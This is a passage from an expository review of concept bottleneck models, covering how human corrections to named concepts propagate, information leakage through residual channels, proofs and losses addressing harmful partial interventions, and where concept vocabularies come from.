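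In tests on artificial data and photographs, corrections improved accuracy more than they did in earlier models. But after a correction, the model updates other concepts based on which ones usually occur together. If a yellow bird has a black crown, correcting the bird's color to yellow makes the model's value for crown color less accurate, and the user has to correct that too.

Other systems propagate corrections differently. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes earlier work that trains a separate network to update all the concepts when a user changes one. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the normal distribution to unnamed variables, which carry information missing from an incomplete concept set. Correcting "yellow" can also shift an unnamed variable that tends to vary with it. Their training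 loss penalizes wrong answers after all the named concepts have been corrected, which discourages the model from relying on the unnamed variables so much that corrections stop affecting its answers.

Some relations between concepts run in only one direction. If a picture contains no animal, it contains no dog, but a picture without a dog may still contain an animal. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, build this into the geometry of the model. General concepts lie near the centre of a curved space and specific ones further out. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and the concepts inside the cone count as its descendants. When a user switches off a parent concept, the model also switches off every concept for which

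angle from parent to child < η × half-width of the parent's cone

Cones get narrower further from the centre, so a fixed η would miss some true descendants. The team used 10,000 pairs of related terms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, to work out how η should grow with the parent's distance from the centre.

A program tested the method on misclassified images by lowering the value of an influential concept that the labels marked as absent. This corrected 19% more images than it did in a model that treats concepts as independent. The two models also compute their concept values differently, so propagation may not explain the whole difference. Giving the comparison model WordNet's hierarchy did not measurably help, since WordNet contained only 101 of the 613 concepts for one of the datasets.

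### Remembering corrections and sharing the work

A radiologist who corrects a missed spur may have to correct the same mistake again on a later x-ray. Vandenhirtz and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Steinmann and colleagues to store each correction and reapply it automatically to similar cases. This saves work only if the later case needs the same correction. For example, Koh and colleagues mention an artefact that a model might mistake for a bone spur. If the stored correction set "spur" to 0 for every similar-looking x-ray, it could also mark real spurs as absent.

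Another way to save work is to involve a person only when the model is unsure. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures of Sudoku boards, half of them valid. The 27 concepts were whether each row, column and block contained every digit exactly once. If the estimated probability that a board was valid fell between a threshold τ and 1 − τ, the model deferred its decision. A person could then check a few selected concepts, such as the fifth row and the first block, instead of the entire board. The measure of success was

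work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

The models had to be right on 99% of the boards they decided. On clear pictures, an ordinary network could decide 2.6% of boards at this standard, while a concept bottleneck model could decide 79.8% without help.

| Concepts checked per deferred board | Boards decided | Work saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% |
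| Up to 1 | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% |
| All 27 | 88.5% | 74.5% |

Checking everything took more work than it saved, partly because the predictions often remained uncertain for boards that broke only a few rules. The small gains from one or three checks could be due to chance, since the results varied considerably between training runs.

Even if the model has only a 1% chance of misreading each of the 27 concepts, independently of the others, about 24% of boards contain at least one error. At 3%, 56% do. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the pictures blurrier, the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half, and the model decided only 58.8% of boards without help.

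Some software built on language models now uses the same structure. Skirzyński and colleagues describe systems in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action. The questions are the concepts, so a person can correct one answer and let the rule work out the decision from the corrected set.

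### Making an ordinary network correctable

Most networks have no concept layer. Researchers can often find a concept in a network's internal numbers, but Koh and colleagues point out that this is not enough to correct it. Even if some combination of the numbers tracks bone spurs, it is unclear how to change them without affecting anything else the network represents. On the bird data, concepts recovered from an ordinary network were also wrong more often, about 9% of the time compared with 3% for a trained bottleneck.

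One solution keeps the trained network and adds a concept layer on top of it. The layer takes each concept's value from a direction in the network's internal numbers, like the direction for "funny" in the film recommender. A new predictor then learns to compute the answer from these values. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a related method that uses a small set of examples with concept labels to convert one layer of a trained network. Another method, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues cite, fine-tunes the network and needs concept labels only for a small validation set.

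Converting a network can reduce its accuracy if its internal numbers contain useful information that the concepts do not. According to Galliamov and colleagues, these models typically need an extra path around the concepts to compete with ordinary networks. Correcting the concepts does not change what passes along that path.

### Large gains, with help from the labels

Some researchers have recently reported large gains from corrections on much harder tasks. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a model that computes concept values for an image and for each class name, then picks the class whose values best match the image's. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

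Their main intervention is gentler than the one in the knee example. It adds a fixed amount to every concept that the stored labels mark as present:

new value = old value + s × δ

The unit δ is the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept values, and s sets the strength. The table compares the results at different strengths to the results of replacing every concept value with its yes-or-no label.

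| Correction | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – |
| Add 0.5 δ | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| Add 1 δ | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% |
| Add 2 δ | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% |
| Replace all values | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% |

Stronger corrections fixed more errors but also made more right answers wrong, and right answers outnumbered errors by more than four to one. Replacement did worst. Shi and colleagues point out that it discards how strongly each concept appears and treats every concept missing from the labels as absent. As a check, they shuffled the labels so that the mild correction applied to the wrong concepts. Accuracy was then 81.08%, so the gain depended on which concepts the correction raised.

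The labels came from an object detector, not people, and they may have revealed the correct class. For each training image, Shi and colleagues asked the detector only about concepts associated with the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, every correction favoured concepts on the true class's list. In another experiment, they removed every concept not on that list. This alone raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, without any information about which of the listed concepts the image contained. A person who did not already know the class could not make that correction, so 87.06% probably overestimates what a real user would achieve.

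The same problem is more obvious in a system that replaces the list of concepts with ordinary prose. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use one model to write captions for an image, remove any class names, and train a second model to classify the image from the captions alone. A user can correct the captions in any words, including ones no designer thought to list. In the test, a program looked up each image's true class and added the most important concept for that class to the caption, whether or not the feature was visible in that image. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds, and by 12 to 13 points on flowers and everyday objects. These figures cover only the 20 classes the model most often got wrong in each dataset.

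### When the person is sometimes wrong

Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the perfect labels with less reliable sources of corrections. The task was to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, using seven concepts such as foot shape and whether the robot had knees. One source was a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. Another was a language model that looked at the picture. The table shows the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model, which scored 84.5% without corrections.

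| Source of corrections | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

With true labels, nearly all the benefit came from the first correction. The simulated expert also helped most when it corrected only one concept. Further corrections made the results worse, probably because the model already identified some of those concepts more reliably than the expert did. At best, the expert's corrections brought the concept model roughly level with an ordinary network, which scored 88% on this task without help.

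The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its corrections slightly reduced accuracy. Its mistakes were concentrated on the robots' knees, where it did no better than guessing. The concept model could not detect knees either, so knees most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the benefits of the two sources swapped as well.

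Removing a concept that the model reads badly can make corrections less useful. When Skirzyński and colleagues tried a constraint that reduced the weight on knees to zero, accuracy before corrections went up. But correcting every concept with true labels then added only one or two points, compared with about eight in the original model, so the original was more accurate after correction.

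## Why can a true correction make the answer worse?

A clinician can set a concept to exactly what the x-ray shows and get a less accurate grade than before. This differs from the robot test, where corrections from true labels raised accuracy and unreliable sources caused the problems. True corrections are most likely to do harm when the named concepts don't cover the whole task. The model then has to get the missing information some other way, and correcting a named concept can make it inconsistent with that information.

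### What the named concepts leave out

Suppose the true severity of a patient's arthritis is

severity = spur + narrowing

where each finding counts 1 if present and 0 if absent, and suppose the model's only named concept is the spur. A patient with a spur may then have a severity of 1 or 2. A concept set is incomplete if the answer remains uncertain even for someone who has the true value of every named concept:

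H(Y | C) > 0

Y is the answer and C is the set of named concepts. The conditional entropy H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. If half of patients have narrowing whether or not they have a spur, H(Y | C) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

A strict bottleneck computes its answer from the named concepts alone, so it can't remove this uncertainty. An ordinary network may be able to, depending on what the input shows. The information that the input X adds to the concepts is

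I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, X)

An x-ray that clearly shows the narrowing supplies the whole bit of information missing from the concept set. If x-rays couldn't show narrowing, the concept set would still be incomplete, but an ordinary network would do no better than the bottleneck model.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this into a completeness score, which divides the information the concepts give about the answer by the information the concepts and the input give together. If half the patients also have spurs, independently of narrowing, the concepts and the input together give 1.5 bits about the severity. The spur gives 0.5 of those bits, so the score is one third.

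The loss of accuracy can be severe. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) used photographs in 100 classes, and the only concepts were 20 broader groups of five classes each. A strict bottleneck picked the right class 11% of the time. When it was given the true group for every photograph, it reached 20%, the same as guessing among the group's five classes.

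### Two ways past the bottleneck

Concept values can give the predictor information that the concepts' meanings leave out, which is called leakage. Havasi and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If training rewards right answers, the encoder may learn to give fur a slightly higher probability than tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs. The predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities.

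Suppose a model gives a dog 0.95 for fur and 0.97 for tail. A user who can see the fur sets its value to 1. The correction is true, but fur now scores higher than tail, and the answer changes to "cat".

A model can rely almost entirely on leakage instead of its concepts. Havasi and colleagues trained a model to identify birds, with very little weight on getting the concepts right. It identified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1%. Such models quickly became less accurate as a program corrected their concepts.

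The second way is to deliberately add a residual channel r(x), which gives the predictor some unnamed numbers alongside the named concepts, so the output becomes f(g(x), r(x)). On the 100-class photographs, adding one raised accuracy from 11% to 60%. The usual correction procedure changes the named value but not the residual channel.

### The spur that counts twice

In the knee example, the residual channel should learn to report narrowing. But training rewards only a correct total, which the channel can also produce by reporting narrowing and adding 1 whenever the concept detector misses a spur. The table follows one patient who has both narrowing and a spur.

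| | Spur | Residual channel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True findings | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model's first answer | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After the clinician's correction | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The first answer is right because the channel makes up for the detector's mistake. When the clinician corrects that mistake, the spur counts twice and the grade is one too high. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model's grades are always correct until someone intervenes. The clinician can't see it either, because the screen shows that the detector missed the spur but not that the channel compensated for it.

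A residual channel can also duplicate the concepts so thoroughly that correcting them hardly changes the answer. Zabounidis and colleagues tested for this on knee x-rays by replacing each x-ray's concept values with those from another x-ray chosen at random. A model that relies on its concepts should do badly after this swap.

| Model | No corrections | All concepts corrected | Concepts from another x-ray |
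|---|---|---|---|
| No residual channel | 69% | 96% | 39% |
| Ordinary residual channel | 72% | 78% | 67% |
| Residual channel trained to avoid overlap | 67% | 94% | 40% |

The model with the ordinary channel lost only five points when it was given the wrong patient's findings, so the findings had little effect on its answers. The last model was trained with an extra penalty on the estimated mutual information between the channel and the concepts. The penalty restored most of the benefit of corrections, though accuracy without corrections fell slightly.

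The swap can reveal a dependence on the residual channel that ordinary corrections don't show. Correcting every concept gave two bird models the same accuracy, 96%. After the swap, one still scored 60% and the other 19%, so the first relied much more on the residual channel.

### Should designers remove leakage?

Until recently, most researchers in the field treated leakage as a fault to eliminate, because it makes the effects of corrections unpredictable. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the standard design allows it. Training requires the number for "spur" to indicate whether there is a spur, but nothing stops that number from encoding other information. Changing the number may therefore change that other information too.

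Their remedy adds a penalty to keep only the information that belongs to the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the number towards 3 when the training label is "yes" and towards −3 when it is "no". If every x-ray with a spur gets about the same number, that number can't also indicate narrowing. A person making a correction can then set the number to 3 or −3, instead of using the percentiles that Koh and colleagues took from the training data.

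Galliamov and colleagues tested a related penalty and found that accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts a program corrected. Another option is to pass only "yes" or "no" to the predictor, which prevents a code like the one for cats and dogs. In the same researchers' tests, these models started with much lower accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections.

Cleaning up the concept values does not supply the missing concepts, so Havasi and colleagues combined yes-or-no concepts with a residual channel. They found that corrections still worked well even when the model was trained on only some of the concepts. Their training procedure probably helped. They trained the predictor on the true concept values together with the channel, so the detector's mistakes were absent from its training and nothing pushed the channel to compensate for them.

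### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) rejects the aim of removing all leakage. Labelling every relevant concept is expensive, and designers can't always foresee which ones a task will need. Automatically generated concept lists don't fully solve this, since models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If concept sets are usually incomplete, a model without leakage will usually be inaccurate, and people may not want to use it even if it is easy to correct.

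The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a model with a separate residual channel R, they are

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here Ĉᵢ is the model's value for concept i, Cᵢ is the true value, and the subscript −i means all the other concepts. Sufficiency means the channel contains all the information the input gives about the answer beyond the named concepts. In the knee example, the channel must reveal the narrowing. Localisation means the model's value for a concept adds as much information about the answer as the true value would. It fails if the channel already contains a copy of the spur value, because the spur value then adds nothing.

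To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the fully corrected case. During training, the system replaces every concept value with its true value and measures the error in the resulting answer:

L_int = average of L_Y( f(true concepts, residual channel), y )

This loss penalises the channel that counts the spur twice. When the true spur value is filled in, that channel makes the answer one too high for every patient whose spur the detector misses. A channel that encodes only narrowing causes no error.

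The link to sufficiency follows from the loss that classifiers normally use. If the predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach with true concepts is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends on the data, not the model, so training can lower the loss only by increasing the second term, the information the channel adds. There is no similar proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it tends to follow because networks favour simple solutions, and reading a concept from where corrections arrive is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

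The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers, trained with the new loss, identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well. Corrections improved its accuracy further, although the same design had barely responded to them when trained without the new loss.

The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of the five with the strict one. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5, and a leaky model trained without the new loss shared 2.0 with the strict one.

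These results show that leakage doesn't have to ruin corrections. The paper's defence of leaky models as explanations is weaker. It argues that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing. But the concept values in a strict bottleneck fully determine its answer, even if that answer is poor. In a leaky model, an unnamed number may have determined the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may cause trouble on unfamiliar kinds of data.

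Even when Zabounidis and colleagues trained their predictors with true concept values, the ordinary residual channel still weakened corrections on knee x-rays. One possible reason is that a large channel can memorise the training answers. To guard against this on a dataset with only about 20 pictures per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the channel during training.

### A proof that the conditions don't prevent harm

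Espinosa Zarlenga's paper acknowledges that benign leakage alone can't ensure useful corrections, because the outcome also depends on how the predictor uses the information. In October 2026, a group that included Espinosa Zarlenga proved how bad the outcome can be. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

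harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction

A positive number means that true corrections made the answers worse on average.

Their theorem takes any error rate p between 0 and ½ and any positive number n. For each such pair, there is a model whose concept detector is wrong with probability p, and in which correcting the concept raises the average squared error by at least n × p. Localisation holds exactly in this model. Sufficiency falls short by

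h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which approaches zero as p does. By making p small and n large enough, one can satisfy the two conditions as closely as one likes and still have as much harm as one likes.

The proof constructs such a model. In terms of the knee example, a spur adds 1 to the severity, and narrowing, which has no name in the model, adds 3. Each is present in half of patients, independently of the other. The residual channel records whether narrowing differs from the detector's value for the spur, rather than narrowing itself, with 1 for "different" and 0 for "the same". The predictor combines the spur value with the channel to calculate whether there is narrowing.

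Suppose a patient has both findings and a true severity of 4. The detector misses the spur and gives it a value of 0. Narrowing is 1, so the channel records "different". The predictor receives the spur value of 0 and "different", correctly infers narrowing, and outputs 0 + 3 = 3. The answer is 1 too low because the detector missed the spur.

The clinician now sets the spur to 1, but the channel still reads "different". The predictor infers from the new value that there is no narrowing and outputs 1 + 0 = 1, so the error grows from 1 to 3. If the detector is wrong for one patient in ten, corrections raise the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, if the detector is wrong for a fraction p of patients and narrowing adds b to the answer, the average squared error rises from p to b²p. The proof sets b = √(n + 1), which makes the increase exactly n × p.

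The theorem shows that a true correction can make the answer worse, but not how often this happens. With a detector that is wrong 1% of the time, sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 of a bit, but narrowing must count about ten times as much as the spur to raise the average squared error by 1. A real network might never learn such an odd channel. Training for the fully corrected case would also discourage it, since a channel that recorded narrowing directly would do better. The cause of the error does carry over to real models. The predictor uses the concept value to interpret the channel, so changing one without the other can change what it infers from both.

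### Harm before the last correction

Training for the fully corrected case ensures good results only once someone has corrected every concept. The model can still do badly when only some of them have been corrected.

Suppose both findings now have names, and the model adds their scores. A patient has a spur but no narrowing, and the model wrongly scores the spur 0 and the narrowing 1. The total is 1, which happens to be right. Correcting the spur raises the total to 2, and then correcting the narrowing brings it back to 1. Someone who stops after the first correction gets a worse answer than if they had corrected nothing.

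Verghese and colleagues therefore add a loss for individual steps. For a set S of concepts already corrected and one further concept i, it is

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)

In the example, the squared error goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The first step adds 1 to the penalty. The second adds nothing, because improvements don't offset harmful steps. L_int is zero throughout, since it depends only on the final answer.

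A model with 50 concepts has too many possible steps to check, so training samples five at a time, choosing at random how many concepts are already correct, which ones they are and which comes next. The penalty can change the residual channel and the predictor but not the concept detector, so training can't reduce the penalty by making the concept predictions less accurate. The full loss adds L_int and L_mono, each with its own weight, to the usual training loss. The two are useful together because a model whose output didn't depend on its concepts would have no penalty under L_mono, even though correcting those concepts would do nothing, and L_int trains the model to use them.

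Verghese and colleagues first tried the losses on artificial data with five named concepts and 2 to 15 unnamed ones. With only five named concepts, they could test all 120 orders of correcting them. Without either loss, 84% of orders passed through a harmful state. L_int removed the average harm after all five corrections, but not the harm at the steps in between. Adding L_mono reduced the worst harm at those steps by up to 99.7%. Harmful orders were more common when the unnamed concepts mattered more to the answer.

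They then used the bird photographs, which come with 312 labelled attributes. They drew up 80 sets of 50 concepts, ranging from fairly informative to very incomplete. Even when given the true values from the best set, a simple classifier still had about 60% of the uncertainty it would have had if given only how common each species was. For each set, they trained three models with 32 unnamed numbers each and tested them on the same 512 random correction orders.

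| Training | Accuracy before corrections | Orders with a harmful intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.9% | not given |
| With L_int | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| With L_int and L_mono | 78.1% | 51.4% |

With standard training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, the same corrections lowered it by 0.0019, but almost every order of making them still passed through a state that was worse than no correction. L_mono removed many of these states and made the rest much milder, and the average largest increase in loss along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

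These amounts are small. A loss increase of 0.0054 lowers the probability the model gives to the right species by about half a percent of its value, on a geometric average. The test counted a state as harmful if the loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth, so the 91.2% measures how common harm was, not how serious. The benefit of corrections was also small. After L_int training, correcting all 50 concepts raised that probability by about 0.2% of its value.

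However, these figures are all averages over the test photographs, so a correction that makes no difference on average can still spoil the answer for one bird and improve it for another. Random orders may also be unrealistic, since a person would probably start with the most obvious mistakes. Verghese and colleagues add that some intermediate states combine concept values that would never occur together. A predictor can go wrong on these combinations even when the concept set is complete.

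### Letting a correction change the unnamed part

L_int and L_mono train the model to handle a residual channel that stays the same during a correction. The residual stochastic model that Marcou and colleagues published in October 2026 changes the channel's unnamed numbers too, using the same rule that spread a correction from a yellow body to a yellow crown.

In the example of the spur that counts twice, the channel should fall by 1 when the clinician raises the spur from 0 to 1. If the learned covariance between spur and channel is the negative of the spur's variance, the rule lowers the channel from 2 to 1, and the total stays at 2. The real model applies the rule to scores and then converts them to yes-or-no values, but the correction spreads in the same way.

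This works only if the model has learned how the spur and the channel vary together for a single x-ray, and Marcou and colleagues warn that it may not have. Its predictions for the two could rise and fall together across patients because both come from the same image, even if the covariance it predicts for any one image is close to zero. A correction would then leave the channel almost unchanged.

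The table shows accuracy before corrections on two incomplete tasks.

| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Stochastic model, no residual channel | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Residual stochastic model | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The residual channel recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on animals, and on birds the model did better than the ordinary network. Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised its accuracy above 90%. L_int became essential as the channel grew. With 20 unnamed numbers in the channel, the model responded to corrections even without L_int. With 500, its accuracy hardly changed as a program corrected the concepts, but adding L_int made it respond about as well as the smaller version.

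The main experiments varied the training loss and the size of the channel but did not switch off the spreading of corrections, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from updating the channel. Marcou and colleagues also measured average accuracy after random corrections. That average can rise even if some corrections make answers worse.

### Which true value?

Corrections raised the accuracy of Marcou and colleagues' bird model from 68% to above 90%, while those in Verghese and colleagues' experiment barely helped. The models differ in many ways, but much of the gap may come from the labels. Verghese and colleagues used the labels that annotators gave to each photograph, whereas Marcou and colleagues used the idealised labels that Koh and colleagues introduced, which give every bird of a species the same concept values. A simple classifier given only the 22 true values from the idealised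 labels identified 84.9% of the birds, far more than an ordinary network could from the photographs. Correcting a concept in Marcou and colleagues' model therefore gave it information about the species that the photograph might not show.

Zabounidis and colleagues tried both kinds of label on a strict bottleneck with no residual channel. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 75% to 99% with the idealised labels, but lowered it from 47% to 37% with the labels for individual photographs. The photograph labels are noisy, so some of the corrections were probably wrong. Others may have been true of the photograph but unhelpful for identifying the species. For instance, a model that has learned what crows usually look like may predict black wings for a crow whose wings look grey in poor light. Changing the value to grey would remove a useful clue.

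## Where does the shared vocabulary come from?

Before anyone can correct a term, somebody has to choose it and decide what counts as an instance of it. For example, whether a crow has "black wings" can depend on whether the term describes the photograph or the species. Experts can write the list of terms, or software can extract terms from documents, get them from a language model, or find them inside a trained model. These sources differ in cost and in how well their terms match what people mean.

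### Why use people's words at all?

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that AI systems need a symbolic interface, a layer of terms in which they explain themselves and take advice, whatever representations they use internally. The interface is for people's benefit, and they leave open whether machines need symbols to reason well. Without shared terms, people would have to learn to read the machine's internal representations, which they call "a rather poor way for us to design our future", or the two sides would have to exchange raw material such as images, videos and recorded movements. Such exchanges can work for skills people can't put into words, but they demand a lot of attention and are a clumsy way to convey something a person could simply state. People must also already understand the terms, because abstractions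 a machine forms to work efficiently may mean nothing to anyone else.

An earlier experiment supports the point about attention. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) used a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, in which the box would not move until the player turned on a switch. When players tried an impossible move, one group read which condition was missing, and the other saw a heatmap of the areas an AI player would attend to, which always included the switch. The 23 people who got written explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, and the 25 who got heatmaps took 134 seconds. This puzzle favours words, though, because its rule fits in a short phrase.

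The most serious objection is that terms applied to an unreadable model may only approximate its reasons. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this and list it among the open research problems. Their answer, drawn from the 2020 work, is to approximate only the part of the model that the user's question concerns and to state how reliable the approximation is. Suppose a system playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge plans to jump over a skull, and the user asks why it doesn't walk left. The system needs one condition that explains why walking left would fail, and the condition only has to hold in situations close to the two plans. The system also calculates the probability that the explanation is right and can withhold explanations below a threshold. Sreedharan and colleagues wanted this safeguard because explanations built from a user's own terms can easily confirm what the user already believes.

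This is a good answer for questions about what would happen, since the system can try the move in its own model and check the result. It helps less when someone asks why a recommender ranked a paper first, because there is no move to try and the reason lies in the calculation.

The interface also has to carry advice from the person to the system. Kambhampati and colleagues describe EXPAND, a system in which a person trains a game-playing program by judging its actions and naming the objects that matter. The program learns from pixels, so an object detector converts the names into regions of the screen that the program can use.

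### What each source of terms costs

When experts write the list of concepts, most of the effort goes into labelling. The bird dataset from the earlier sections has 112 concepts and about 4,800 training photographs, so labelling every pair takes more than half a million judgements. These labels produce well-matched concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trained a standard concept bottleneck model on them and scored how well its concept values matched people's labels, with 1 as a perfect match. The model scored 0.91 on birds and 0.75 on photographs of celebrities. Users can also write the list. Six students who had played the Sokoban puzzle gave Sreedharan and colleagues 25 different concepts that they thought mattered.

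Mining words from documents takes much less work, but words that occur together don't necessarily describe the same concept. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) tried this on restaurant reviews with a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same texts. They steered one topic towards pleasant ambience. Its top five words included "vibe", but also "watch" and "playing". A topic meant to capture the texture of food included "vegas". Overall, the topics agreed with the intended concepts only 60% of the time.

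A language model can propose terms for almost any task. Some of its proposals are useless for images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "spicy" and "loud", which no picture can show. Other proposals are reasonable but not what the user had in mind. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) tested Modeling Collaborator, in which a language model expands a phrase such as "healthy food" into a detailed definition. Judged against participants' own labels, the expanded definitions did slightly better than the bare phrase in three of four comparisons and worse in the fourth.

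De Santis and colleagues look for terms inside a trained image model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network used to find nameable units in recommenders. For each unit, they show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, some of them deliberately similar to the first ten, and GPT-4.1 suggests a name. They regard the name as "only a hypothesis" about what the unit does, so they don't use the unit itself as the concept. Instead, GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images for each name, in grids of 25, and they train a new concept layer on those labels. This takes about 40 queries per concept and no human labelling.

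The resulting models predicted their concepts better than earlier ones did. But the same language model supplied the names and the labels, so the result doesn't show that people would use the words the same way. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which 72 people had to find the image that didn't belong in a set of five and name other sets in one or two words. Some units may have no suitable name. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model marks a unit "Unlabelable" if the sentences that activate it most have nothing clear in common.

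### From a word to a classifier

A term on a list does nothing until the system can tell where it applies. Sreedharan and colleagues ground each term in four steps:

1. Someone provides examples of situations where the term applies and where it doesn't.
2. A program trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each term.
3. New examples show how often the classifier is wrong.
4. Later inferences treat the classifier's answers as evidence with that error rate, not as facts.

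The fourth step matters when the system looks for why walking left fails. The system lists the terms that are false where the move fails, such as "no skull on the left", and samples nearby situations where the move works. If a term is false in any of those, the move can't require it. One such case would rule the term out if the classifiers were perfect, but because they aren't, it only lowers the term's probability.

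Suppose "no skull on the left" starts with a 50% chance of being the requirement and is true in 80% of all situations, and its classifier is right 99% of the time. In a situation where the move works, the classifier answers "true" with probability 0.99 if the term is required. If the term is irrelevant, the probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794. Each "true" therefore multiplies the odds that the term is required by 0.99/0.794, or about 1.25, and ten of them raise the chance to 90%. A single "false" then lowers it to 31%. If the classifier were right only 90% of the time, the same eleven answers would leave the chance at 73%, because the "false" would be more likely to be a mistake.

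In the experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the classifiers were right 99.7% of the time on average, and the system identified the correct requirement in every test. In one test, though, it assigned that requirement a probability of only 51%, because the condition was so common that its presence when the move worked was weak evidence that the move required it. The classifiers' accuracy was unusually high because they read the game's memory and because scripts could produce as many examples as they needed.

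For photographs, many researchers now use a vision-language model, which connects images with text, instead of a person for the first step. Debole and colleagues compared three of these models with people's labels for the same lists of concepts. Each cell of the table gives precision first, then recall. Precision falls when a model reports concepts that aren't in the photograph, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are.

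| Model | Artificial shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The worst results were for simple shapes and colours, which must have appeared often in these models' training data. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-generated scenes were too unlike the models' training images. They chose fairly small models because larger ones cost more to run, so current models may well do better. But *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) finds that replacing experts with such models can make concepts less accurate, and proposes adding a few expert labels.

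A model can give accurate answers even when its concepts are poorly grounded. On the celebrity photographs, the task was to predict the person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. A model trained on CLIP's scores reached an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the model trained on people's labels. But its concept values matched people's labels much less well, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.75. A user who corrected "necktie" in the CLIP-trained model might be changing a number that has little to do with neckties.

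### One word, two meanings

Even careful grounding has to follow someone's idea of the term. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "gourmet tuna". A graduate student may think a well-made tuna sandwich qualifies, while a sushi chef may not, though both would accept "gourmet tuna" as a sensible term for a recipe service. If the service learned the term from the student, it might recommend a sandwich to the chef "because of: gourmet tuna". Nothing on the screen would show the chef that the service uses the term differently. As with "BERT" on a genetics paper, a thumbs-down would backfire, because it would push away the sashimi the chef wanted.

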